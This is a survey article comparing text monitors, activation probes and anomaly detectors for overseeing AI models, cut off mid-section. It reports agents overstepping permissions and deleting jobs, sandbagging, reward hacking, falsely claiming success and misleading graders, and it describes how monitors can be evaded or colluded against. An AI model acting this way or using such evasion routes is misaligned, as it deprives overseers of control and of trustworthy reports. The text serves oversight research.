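# Behavioural monitoring, activation probing and anomaly detection for AI systems compared

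## What the three kinds of monitor read and what they need

AI monitoring means scoring an AI system's activity for signs of misbehaviour while the system is in use. The monitor is the system that does the scoring, and the monitored model is the AI model whose activity it scores. Spam filters and intrusion detectors do a similar job for email and computer networks, but an AI monitor has to cover a general-purpose model. Such a model can draft a contract, repair a program or delete a database, and its makers cannot list in advance everything it might do wrong.

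Misbehaviour can begin with the user or with the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, separates the two by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm, as when a hacker asks for help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, as when a model gives confident answers that satisfy human checkers but that it knows are wrong. The paper sets honest mistakes aside, but the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes them among the things an overseer may need to catch.

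METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third parties and governments already use AI models as monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that by November 2026 such monitors had become the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

A developer can monitor an AI model in broadly three ways. In behavioural monitoring, a second AI reads what the model receives, writes and does. In activation probing, a small classifier, called a probe, reads the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. In anomaly detection, a detector flags whatever departs from normal, without needing a description of misbehaviour.

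### From tokens to activations and back to text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare word is usually split into several. The model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it first replaces each input token with the matching list. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, then runs a further calculation on each list separately. The lists that a layer outputs are called its activations.

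Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token in each, so a single token produces about 131,000 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process for the new token, which has its own activations.

These numbers carry no labels. No entry in the list stands for "this code is insecure", and a person who looked at the 4,096 values would learn nothing from them, so a monitor has to learn from data how to interpret them. Activations are also harder to obtain than text. The software that runs a model normally discards most of them after use, so an operator who wants to monitor them must capture them while the model runs. A business that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text.

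Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is ordinary text, which the model produces token by token like the rest of its output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns against treating it as a transcript of what happened inside the model, because models have given logical arguments for answers they had actually picked based on a hint they should not have used. A monitor should therefore treat written reasoning as text, however much it may reveal about the computation.

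An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It may browse the internet, run code or work with other agents. To act, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command to run or a page to open. Ordinary software around the model recognises the call, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another call. The full record of a run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory and can span hours.

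Even an agent's actions pass through text before they take effect, so a text monitor can cover a lot. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reconstructs how a generic leading AI company probably monitors its internal agents, drawing mainly on model cards, company risk reports and research papers. In that reconstruction, a highly capable AI receives the whole conversation, including written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A further step filters and summarises its findings, and people audit a limited share of them.

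### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly every monitor gives each case a score, which the operator then compares with a threshold. A case may be a message, a tool call or an entire trajectory. The score may be a probability of harm from a trained classifier, a rating from a general model prompted to give one, or a distance.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the distance version. It is a guardrail, a separate model that screens the prompts going into software built on a language model. For each prompt, the guardrail averages the activations of its own second-to-last layer over all the tokens to get one list of numbers. It then measures how far that list is from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt in its training data, adjusting for how much the training prompts vary in each direction. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds the threshold, the prompt resembles neither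 kind and the guardrail flags it as unfamiliar.

Setting a threshold means choosing between two kinds of error. To define them, suppose a monitor scores 1,000 agent runs, and careful inspection afterwards finds misbehaviour in 50 of them.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

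Recall is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real misbehaviour, here 40 of 59, or 68%. About a third of the flagged runs a reviewer opens will therefore be harmless.

Lowering the threshold so that the monitor flags 47 of the bad runs and 95 of the harmless ones raises recall to 94% and the false positive rate to 10%. Precision drops to 33%, because harmless runs are so much more common that even 10% of them outnumber the flagged bad runs. In real use, misbehaviour is generally rarer than one run in twenty, which lowers precision further.

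Since all three figures change with the threshold, researchers often compare monitors using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the fraction of all possible pairs of one misbehaving and one harmless run in which the misbehaving run gets the higher score. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs here, so if the misbehaving run scores higher in 45,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. A monitor that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

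AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones no operator would tolerate because the monitor would flag a third of all harmless work. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how much they catch at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the figure that matters for most deployments.

### Anthropic's three kinds of monitoring

The division into three kinds of monitor comes from *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a selection of open problems for outside researchers. The Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in January 2025. It has separate entries for behavioural monitoring, activation monitoring and anomaly detection.

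In behavioural monitoring, a second AI screens the inputs and outputs of the first. The hope is that the second could keep a deployment safe even if nobody can confirm that the first is trustworthy. Anthropic worries that the monitor's misses might cluster in episodes where the monitored model is trying to cause harm, either because that model has found a way to defeat the monitor or because the two systems collude.

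This objection is serious. If the monitor above, with its recall of 80%, missed cases at random, a model that misbehaved on five separate occasions would escape notice every time with probability 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, which an operator could accept. If the model instead misbehaves only in ways that this monitor happens to miss, the chance of escaping all five times is close to one, and the operator can infer almost nothing from the 80% measured in the test. Behavioural monitoring therefore depends heavily on whether the test cases resemble the misbehaviour that a capable and unwilling model would choose.

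Activation monitoring uses a probe on the monitored model's own hidden states instead of a second model that reads its output. Anthropic is optimistic about this approach because the activations correspond to the monitored model's own reasoning and because that model has difficulty controlling them. In its example of insecure code, a weak text monitor may not be good enough at programming to spot a vulnerability that a stronger model has written, and the stronger model might also write the code so that the flaw is hard to see. A probe could avoid both problems if the stronger model's activations differ between the secure and insecure code it writes, because the probe would only need to detect that difference rather than understand the program.

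Activation probes can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on. A probe needs examples of what it should detect. A developer rarely has many real cases of its own model writing sabotaged code, so it has to produce substitutes to train the probe on. The probe may then learn a feature that is present in the substitutes but missing from real sabotage. The developer therefore has to check that the probe also detects misbehaviour the model produces of its own accord, which is difficult when there are few real cases to test it on.

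In early 2025 Anthropic saw "signs of life" in activation monitoring but wanted more research before anyone relied on it in products. By May 2026, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), developers had begun to use simple probes for some production purposes, although more elaborate methods of reading a model's internals remained experimental.

Anomaly detection is meant for cases where developers may not know beforehand what a dangerous failure will look like. Anthropic imagines a model deployed with an ordinary monitor that catches typical harmful requests but fails on rare ones, such as a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse). An anomaly detector alongside it would flag inputs unlike anything in the usual data, whether or not they are harmful. People would inspect and label the flagged inputs, then use the labels to improve the ordinary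 monitor.

The team had milder reservations here. It thought it plausible that existing techniques, applied to activations, might already be good enough for this task. People would still have to review what the detector flags, and much of what is unusual in any large service is harmless, such as a user writing in a rare language or a customer with an odd file format. In the post, the team also sketched a bolder use that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet explored. This was to search automatically for inputs on which a strong model behaves in ways that a weaker model would not predict, on the theory that the strong model has understood something there that the weaker one has not.

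### Two questions under the division

Anthropic's three headings make a useful list but a slightly inconsistent classification. Behavioural monitoring and activation probing differ in what the monitor reads. Anomaly detection differs from both in what its builders must know about misbehaviour before they start. The anomaly detector in Anthropic's own example would read activations, as activation probes do.

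It is clearer to classify monitors by whether they read text or activations and by whether they need labelled examples of misbehaviour. Any combination is possible, so there are four categories.

Real systems are easy to find for three of the cells. Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that read user requests and model responses and classify them according to a safety policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) treats both as standard text-based safeguards and contrasts them with its own approach, which uses probes on a model's activations to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits the activations-without-labels cell. One of the simpler detectors it tests averages the activations over its training inputs and scores each new input by how far its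 activation is from that average.

The remaining cell is text without labels. For example, a company might log every tool call that its coding agent makes over a month, and a detector might learn from the log which tools the agent uses, in what order and how often. The detector would then flag a run in which the agent suddenly read password files, because that is rare in the log, even though nobody had labelled it as bad.

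| | Needs labelled examples of misbehaviour | Needs only reference data |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads text** | Llama Guard, which sorts requests and responses by a safety policy | A detector that flags agent runs whose tool calls are rare in past logs |
| **Reads activations** | A probe trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks | A detector that scores an input's distance from the average activation |

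What a monitor reads largely determines who can build it and what it costs to run. Anyone with access to the logs can build a text monitor, whereas a probe requires access to the model's internals. Its builders must also train it afresh for each new model, because the activations will mean different things. But a text monitor requires running a second model over everything it reads. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect knowing falsehoods, suggests that this expense is a likely reason developers have left some agents without such monitors.

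What a monitor reads also affects how easily users can evade it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filtering inputs and outputs for clear violations and known attack patterns, but warns that users can often get around these filters by disguising or rewording their requests. It expects activation monitors to be harder to bypass in many cases, because they are tied to the model's own computation of its response.

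The data a monitor learns from determines what kind of misbehaviour it can find. A classifier trained on labelled examples catches misbehaviour that resembles them. A detector with only reference data can in principle catch misbehaviour that no one has thought of, provided it looks unusual in whatever the detector reads. The detector will miss misbehaviour that looks ordinary, as well as misbehaviour that was already common in the reference data, which it has learned to treat as normal.

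None of these borders is sharp. The most common text monitor today is a general model with written instructions, and it may never have been given a labelled example. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors of this type, describes the method as straightforward and often effective, but says its reliability is poorly understood. Such a monitor still belongs in the left-hand column because someone has to describe misbehaviour to it in advance. The author of that description may have left something out, which is also the main weakness of a set of examples.

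The need for labels is also a matter of degree. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector of unusual text inputs that can be trained without any examples of outliers, but can use however many are available. AdaptiveGuard fits more than one column for a different reason. It flags unfamiliar prompts, but it learns what is familiar from prompts labelled safe or unsafe.

AdaptiveGuard belongs in the upper row even though it computes its distance from activations, because those activations come from the guardrail and not from the model it protects. Its only information about the monitored model's situation is the text of the prompt. The advantages that Anthropic claimed for activation monitoring hold only for a monitor that reads the internals of the model it monitors.

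Even developers of anomaly detectors need some labelled data. They can build a detector without any examples of misbehaviour, but they need some to measure its recall, which is the share of misbehaving cases that it flags.

### Dividing monitors by the point they observe

Monitors can also be sorted by where they sit in the system rather than how they are built. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from some 30 countries, lists five such points (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025): the hardware on which a model runs, its inputs, its internal computations, its chain of thought and its outputs.

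Four of the five fit the table. Inputs, written reasoning and outputs are all text, and the internal computations are the activations. The fifth, hardware, does not fit. A hardware monitor records what computing resources someone uses to train or run a model, and in what configuration, to verify that the work takes place under appropriate conditions. It does not show what the model is saying or doing in a particular conversation.

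The list doesn't cover labels, so it would group a trained probe with an anomaly detector if both read activations. The Singapore Consensus, published eight months later, comes closer to the two questions above. It classifies monitors by their object (inputs, outputs, chains of thought, internal cognition) and independently by their type, with filters, event-loggers and anomaly detectors as examples. The full text of *Loss of Oversight*, which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote at the UK AI Security Institute after interviews with 25 experts, lists five sources of evidence about a model: behaviour, chain of thought, internals, the design of the model's memory, and training that makes models more honest. The last two go well beyond monitoring as the term is used here.

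Dividing monitors by the point they observe also shows when each can act. A monitor on inputs can act before the monitored model has computed anything, which suits misuse, where the harmful intent is often present in the request. It is poorly suited to catching misalignment, which can appear later even when the request is innocent. A monitor on activations can work while the answer is still forming, and *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes part of its value to detecting an unsafe response before the model has produced the dangerous part. A monitor on outputs has the most information but acts last.

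A monitor that runs last may still be early enough for a chatbot, because the operator can hold back a reply until the monitor has scored it. With an agent, there is only a brief chance to block each tool call, after the model has written it and before the software carries it out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. A monitor that takes a minute to score an action can block it only if the agent waits for the result.

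## Using a second AI to screen inputs, outputs and actions

To build a text monitor, a developer writes the policy it will enforce and chooses a model to apply that policy. The developer also decides how much of the activity the monitor reads, whether it runs before or after an action takes effect, and what form its verdict takes. Each choice affects the trade-off between missed misbehaviour, false alarms and cost.

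### Writing the policy

A policy has to describe permitted activity as well as forbidden activity, because the two often look alike. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call their policy a constitution and give it two lists. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes naming common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. The team considered the permitted list essential to stop the monitor from blocking harmless requests.

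A policy for agents must also cover which resources an agent may act on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a text monitor approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this monitor as a general Claude model with a long prompt, three parts of which customers can edit. One lists the customer's services and storage, and by default contains only the code repository the user is working in. Another contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logs and searching for passwords. The third lists exceptions, such as installing a software package that the project already declares.

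Consent is the hardest thing to specify. Whether deleting old versions of a program is harmful depends on whether the user asked for it. Auto mode's prompt treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under the prompt, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction, and a request to clean up does not permit bulk deletion.

### Choosing a model and what it reads

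A developer can change a prompted monitor's policy by editing a page of text, whereas a trained classifier needs many labelled examples but can be smaller and use less computation. Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted models, then switched to trained ones, partly to save computation and partly because training let them fix weaknesses systematically as testers found them.

Giving a monitor more context can make it worse. Auto mode's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve something. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions (prompt injection). When Anthropic put both back, the monitor did worse on a test of overeager actions. When it instead gave the monitor only the tool calls, the monitor missed fewer dangerous actions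 but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

With this design, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor now receives two of the missing facts: whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Ordinary software supplies these facts, so they are less biased by the agent than its explanations would be.

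### Choosing when it runs and what it returns

A monitor that must approve each action before it runs has to be quick. One that reads the logs afterwards can take longer and consider a whole trajectory, but it can only limit the damage.

The form of a monitor's verdict should depend on how it will be used. Blocking an action requires a yes or a no. A graded score is more useful for comparing monitors, because researchers can set the threshold afterwards. METR asked its monitor for a number between 0 and 1 and chose the threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate on runs where the agent did only its assigned task. Human reviewers may want a category, a severity and a quotation from the trajectory, although asking a monitor for these can change its decisions.

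### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine these choices in a trained system. Sharma and colleagues designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly every harmful question in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team generated its training data from the constitution. A model without refusal training wrote requests across the permitted and forbidden categories, along with replies. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks, and it added harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When the policy changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

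One classifier is a language model that reads only the user's input. The team trained it to give its verdict as the next token after the prompt, and to block requests for encoded replies, which a separate output classifier could not decipher because it reads only the reply.

The output classifier scores the reply as it streams to the user. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts off the reply if this estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises the following quantity:

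L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. The label y is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after token t. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it penalises confident mistakes most. L_NTP is the usual error in predicting the next token, and the team added it with weight λ to stabilise training. Even the opening words of a harmful reply count as harmful, so the classifier learns to predict early whether the full reply will be harmful.

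Once the system stops a reply, it cannot reverse that decision. To reflect this, the team also tried replacing each estimate with the highest one so far, which improved performance. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 would become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7.

The team tested two versions. It built the first from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to try to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but this version also refused far too many harmless requests. One attack seemed to succeed until the team found that a software error was releasing up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered.

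The second version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks it had not trained on, it refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and it increased compute by 23.7%. The human test results and the small increase in refusals come from different versions, so the paper does not show that one system achieved both. Anthropic has since replaced the design with Constitutional Classifiers++, which runs its more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

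### Monitors that approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents need permission for risky actions, and people often give it carelessly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. It then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected about 5%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment and none of their own code was at stake, but the gap is large.

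In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without a check from the monitor. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the monitor, which first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking at this step. If it flags an action, it checks the action again and reasons in writing before deciding.

Anthropic measured both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The quick check had a false positive rate of 8.5%, which the second look reduced to 0.4%. But the second look also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

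In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the monitor's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

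False alarms do less harm here than in a chatbot, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can do limited damage, and the monitor judges only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the monitor's effect with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which rejected seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

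On synthetic tests, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or cause harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Auto mode has also stopped serious mistakes at Anthropic. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

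Auto mode's recall depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding trajectories. The monitor missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder test in which outside researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode blocked only 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions.

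| Test cases for auto mode | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Real overeager actions (52) | 83% |
| Synthetic data leaks (1,000) | 94% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the tester study (1,053) | 89% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 93% |
| Actions with deliberately ambiguous permissions (142) | 19% |

These tests used versions of auto mode from different months, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference between 19% and the other figures. Auto mode handles clear dangers well but unclear permissions badly. Part of the shortfall also comes from actions that never reached the monitor, though it still missed 70% of the actions that the rules did send to it.

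### Monitors that read the logs afterwards

AI companies also review what their own staff's agents have done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the research institute GovAI, identified only two companies that had published anything about this kind of monitoring, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's coverage varies widely by type of traffic. The shares below come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page original. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

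| Internal traffic | Monitor and what it reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking output from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 100% |
| Thinking output with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
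| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further step filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to human researchers.

Low coverage can matter far more than a monitor's error rate. If a monitor with 90% recall reads 0.2% of the traffic, it catches a single bad action 0.18% of the time. If an agent takes ten bad actions, each sampled independently, there is still only about a 2% chance that the monitor reads any of them.

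In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during external security tests. ai.rud.is reports that the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all came from the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company's own evaluations now include a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

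Some activity went unmonitored. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

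In a larger gap, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were inactive on contractors' exchanges for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it later ran a prompted Claude model over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An operator can run a text monitor retrospectively if it has kept the text, but usually cannot do this with a probe because operators rarely store activations.

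OpenAI monitors full trajectories, including written reasoning, in all its internal use of GPT-6 Astra, according to the *Safety overview* (2026) that accompanied the model's release in September. It also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls significant computing cost. The overview gives no recall or false positive rate for this monitoring.

### Testing many models as monitors

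Each company tests its own monitor on its own cases, so the results are hard to compare. *AutoMonitor-Bench* gives many models the same task. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, and only one response in each pair shows misbehaviour. Some of the bad responses break explicit safety rules, for example by including insecure code. In others, the model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. The rest involve specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but defeats its purpose.

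The researchers tested 22 models, mostly ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. The models missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Misbehaviour that followed a hint was especially hard to catch, perhaps because the evidence was spread through the reasoning instead of appearing in a single sentence.

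The researchers also compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked for categories, severities and exact quotations.

| Model | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with quotations | False positives, verdict only | False positives, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
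| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four models missed fewer harmful responses with the longer prompt, but three of them flagged many more harmless ones, even though the prompt told them to be conservative. A model that has to look for incriminating quotations seems to find them in innocent text too. But the longer prompt also changed other things, so the quotations may not be the only cause.

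None of these models would be usable alone at such error rates. If 1% of responses were bad, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the shorter prompt would correctly flag 85 of every 10,000 responses and wrongly flag about 3,560. Real traffic should be easier to screen, because the benchmark's harmless responses answer the same requests as its harmful ones, and many of those requests contain deliberate temptations. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are likely to become outdated before the trade-off between misses and false alarms does.

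Training helped only with familiar misbehaviour. A small Qwen model missed 59% of insecure code cases before training on insecure code and none afterwards, with a false positive rate of 3%. But the share of specification gaming in code that it missed rose from 49% to 86%. When trained on all the categories, with 153,581 examples, it still missed 70% of the specification gaming cases. A developer who tested this monitor only on insecure code would see few errors and not discover this weakness.

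### When the monitored model is more capable

A monitor may be weaker than the model it monitors, because of cost or because the newest model is the one that needs monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and understanding what the user wanted. This suggests using the strongest available model as the monitor, perhaps even a copy of the monitored model. The main obstacle is the risk of collusion that Anthropic raised.

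A common approach is to use an earlier model as the monitor, because its developers have better reason to trust it. It may have a longer record of safe use, or it may be too limited to carry out a hidden plan. Anthropic's log monitors are earlier Opus models, which fits this approach. The disadvantage is that the capability gap between the monitor and the model it monitors grows with each new generation.

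The gap in ability between the monitor and the model it watches matters more for some questions than for others. A weaker model can recognise that an agent is sending passwords to an outside website, even if it doesn't know why, but it may be unable to find a subtle flaw in a program that a stronger model wrote. Developers can narrow the gap by asking the monitor simpler questions, giving it facts from other software, or letting it read the stronger model's written reasoning.

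### When no single step looks harmful

A monitor that checks one request at a time can miss harm that only appears across several requests. According to ai.rud.is, this is why Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company had seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests. This kind of monitoring takes computation and also reduces privacy, since some customers currently pay for a service that retains nothing.

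A similar problem arises when one agent delegates a task to another. The instruction appears where a user's message would, so the receiving agent appears to have permission for everything in it. Anthropic therefore runs auto mode's monitor when an agent hands over work, while the monitor can still compare the task with what the human asked for. The monitor runs again when the results come back, because hostile text may have redirected the second agent while it worked.

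### Testing on planted misbehaviour

Ordinary traffic contains too few cases of a model trying to cause harm to show whether a monitor is especially likely to miss them. Developers therefore write or generate trajectories in which an agent does something harmful, mix them into the monitor's input and count how many the monitor flags.

GovAI argues that the published results do not show how well the whole arrangement works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of them, the filter keeps 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. Human error is a concern because, in a related system that checks training tasks, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

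OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. It recommends that companies publish the share of planted transcripts that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

Developers who write both the planted cases and the monitor may overlook the same things in both. Outside testers can reduce this problem. Anthropic never had access to one of Apollo Research's sets of attacks, so it could not adjust auto mode to fit them. On that set, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A person can also play the misbehaving model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher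 who did this inside Anthropic and defeated its monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

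## Letting the monitor read the model's written reasoning

The researcher who defeated Anthropic's monitors kept notes that would have revealed the plan. A reasoning model produces a similar record when it writes a chain of thought before acting, and a developer has to decide whether the text monitor should read it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) compares three kinds of monitor. An action-only monitor sees the tool calls, their results and the final answer. A reasoning-only monitor sees only the chain of thought, and a full monitor sees the whole trajectory. OpenAI generally uses the full monitor in practice and the reasoning-only monitor to measure how much the reasoning reveals by itself.

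Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor most when the action alone doesn't reveal the motive. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge. It then answered a question wrongly, which on its own looks like ignorance, but its reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Deliberately underperforming like this is called sandbagging.

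Much of the early evidence came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in March 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from rival AI companies, institutes and universities, cites their findings that models often write what they are about to do, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack", and that a monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch more than one that sees only actions.

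Some operators can't let a monitor read the model's full reasoning. At the time of OpenAI's study, outside customers could see only summaries of the reasoning from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models. More text can also mislead a monitor, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's prose in auto mode. Guan and colleagues found a few cases in OpenAI's training runs where text in an agent's final response misled the monitor. The agent had probably learned to write that text to mislead the model that graded its work.

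### Why models write down their plans

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a good final result. If nobody grades the reasoning, training does not push the model to make it presentable, and the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. The need arises because information passes upwards through a language model's layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A model with 32 layers can therefore carry a calculation through at most 32 layers before it has to write something down, so a long plan requires using the text as working memory.

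Models often write out their reasoning when they do not need to, but this tendency is weaker protection because nothing forces them to do it and training may remove the habit. OpenAI's tests include tasks that an agent cannot complete because a tool or a vital piece of information is missing. Some agents claimed success anyway, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie, presumably because such a simple lie needs no planning. In the other tests of misbehaviour, nearly all the monitor's misses that Guan and colleagues examined seemed to come from wrong labels.

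### Faithful reasoning and informative reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if it gives a true and complete account of how the model reached its answer. It is informative if a monitor can use it to predict what the model is doing. OpenAI calls this second property monitorability.

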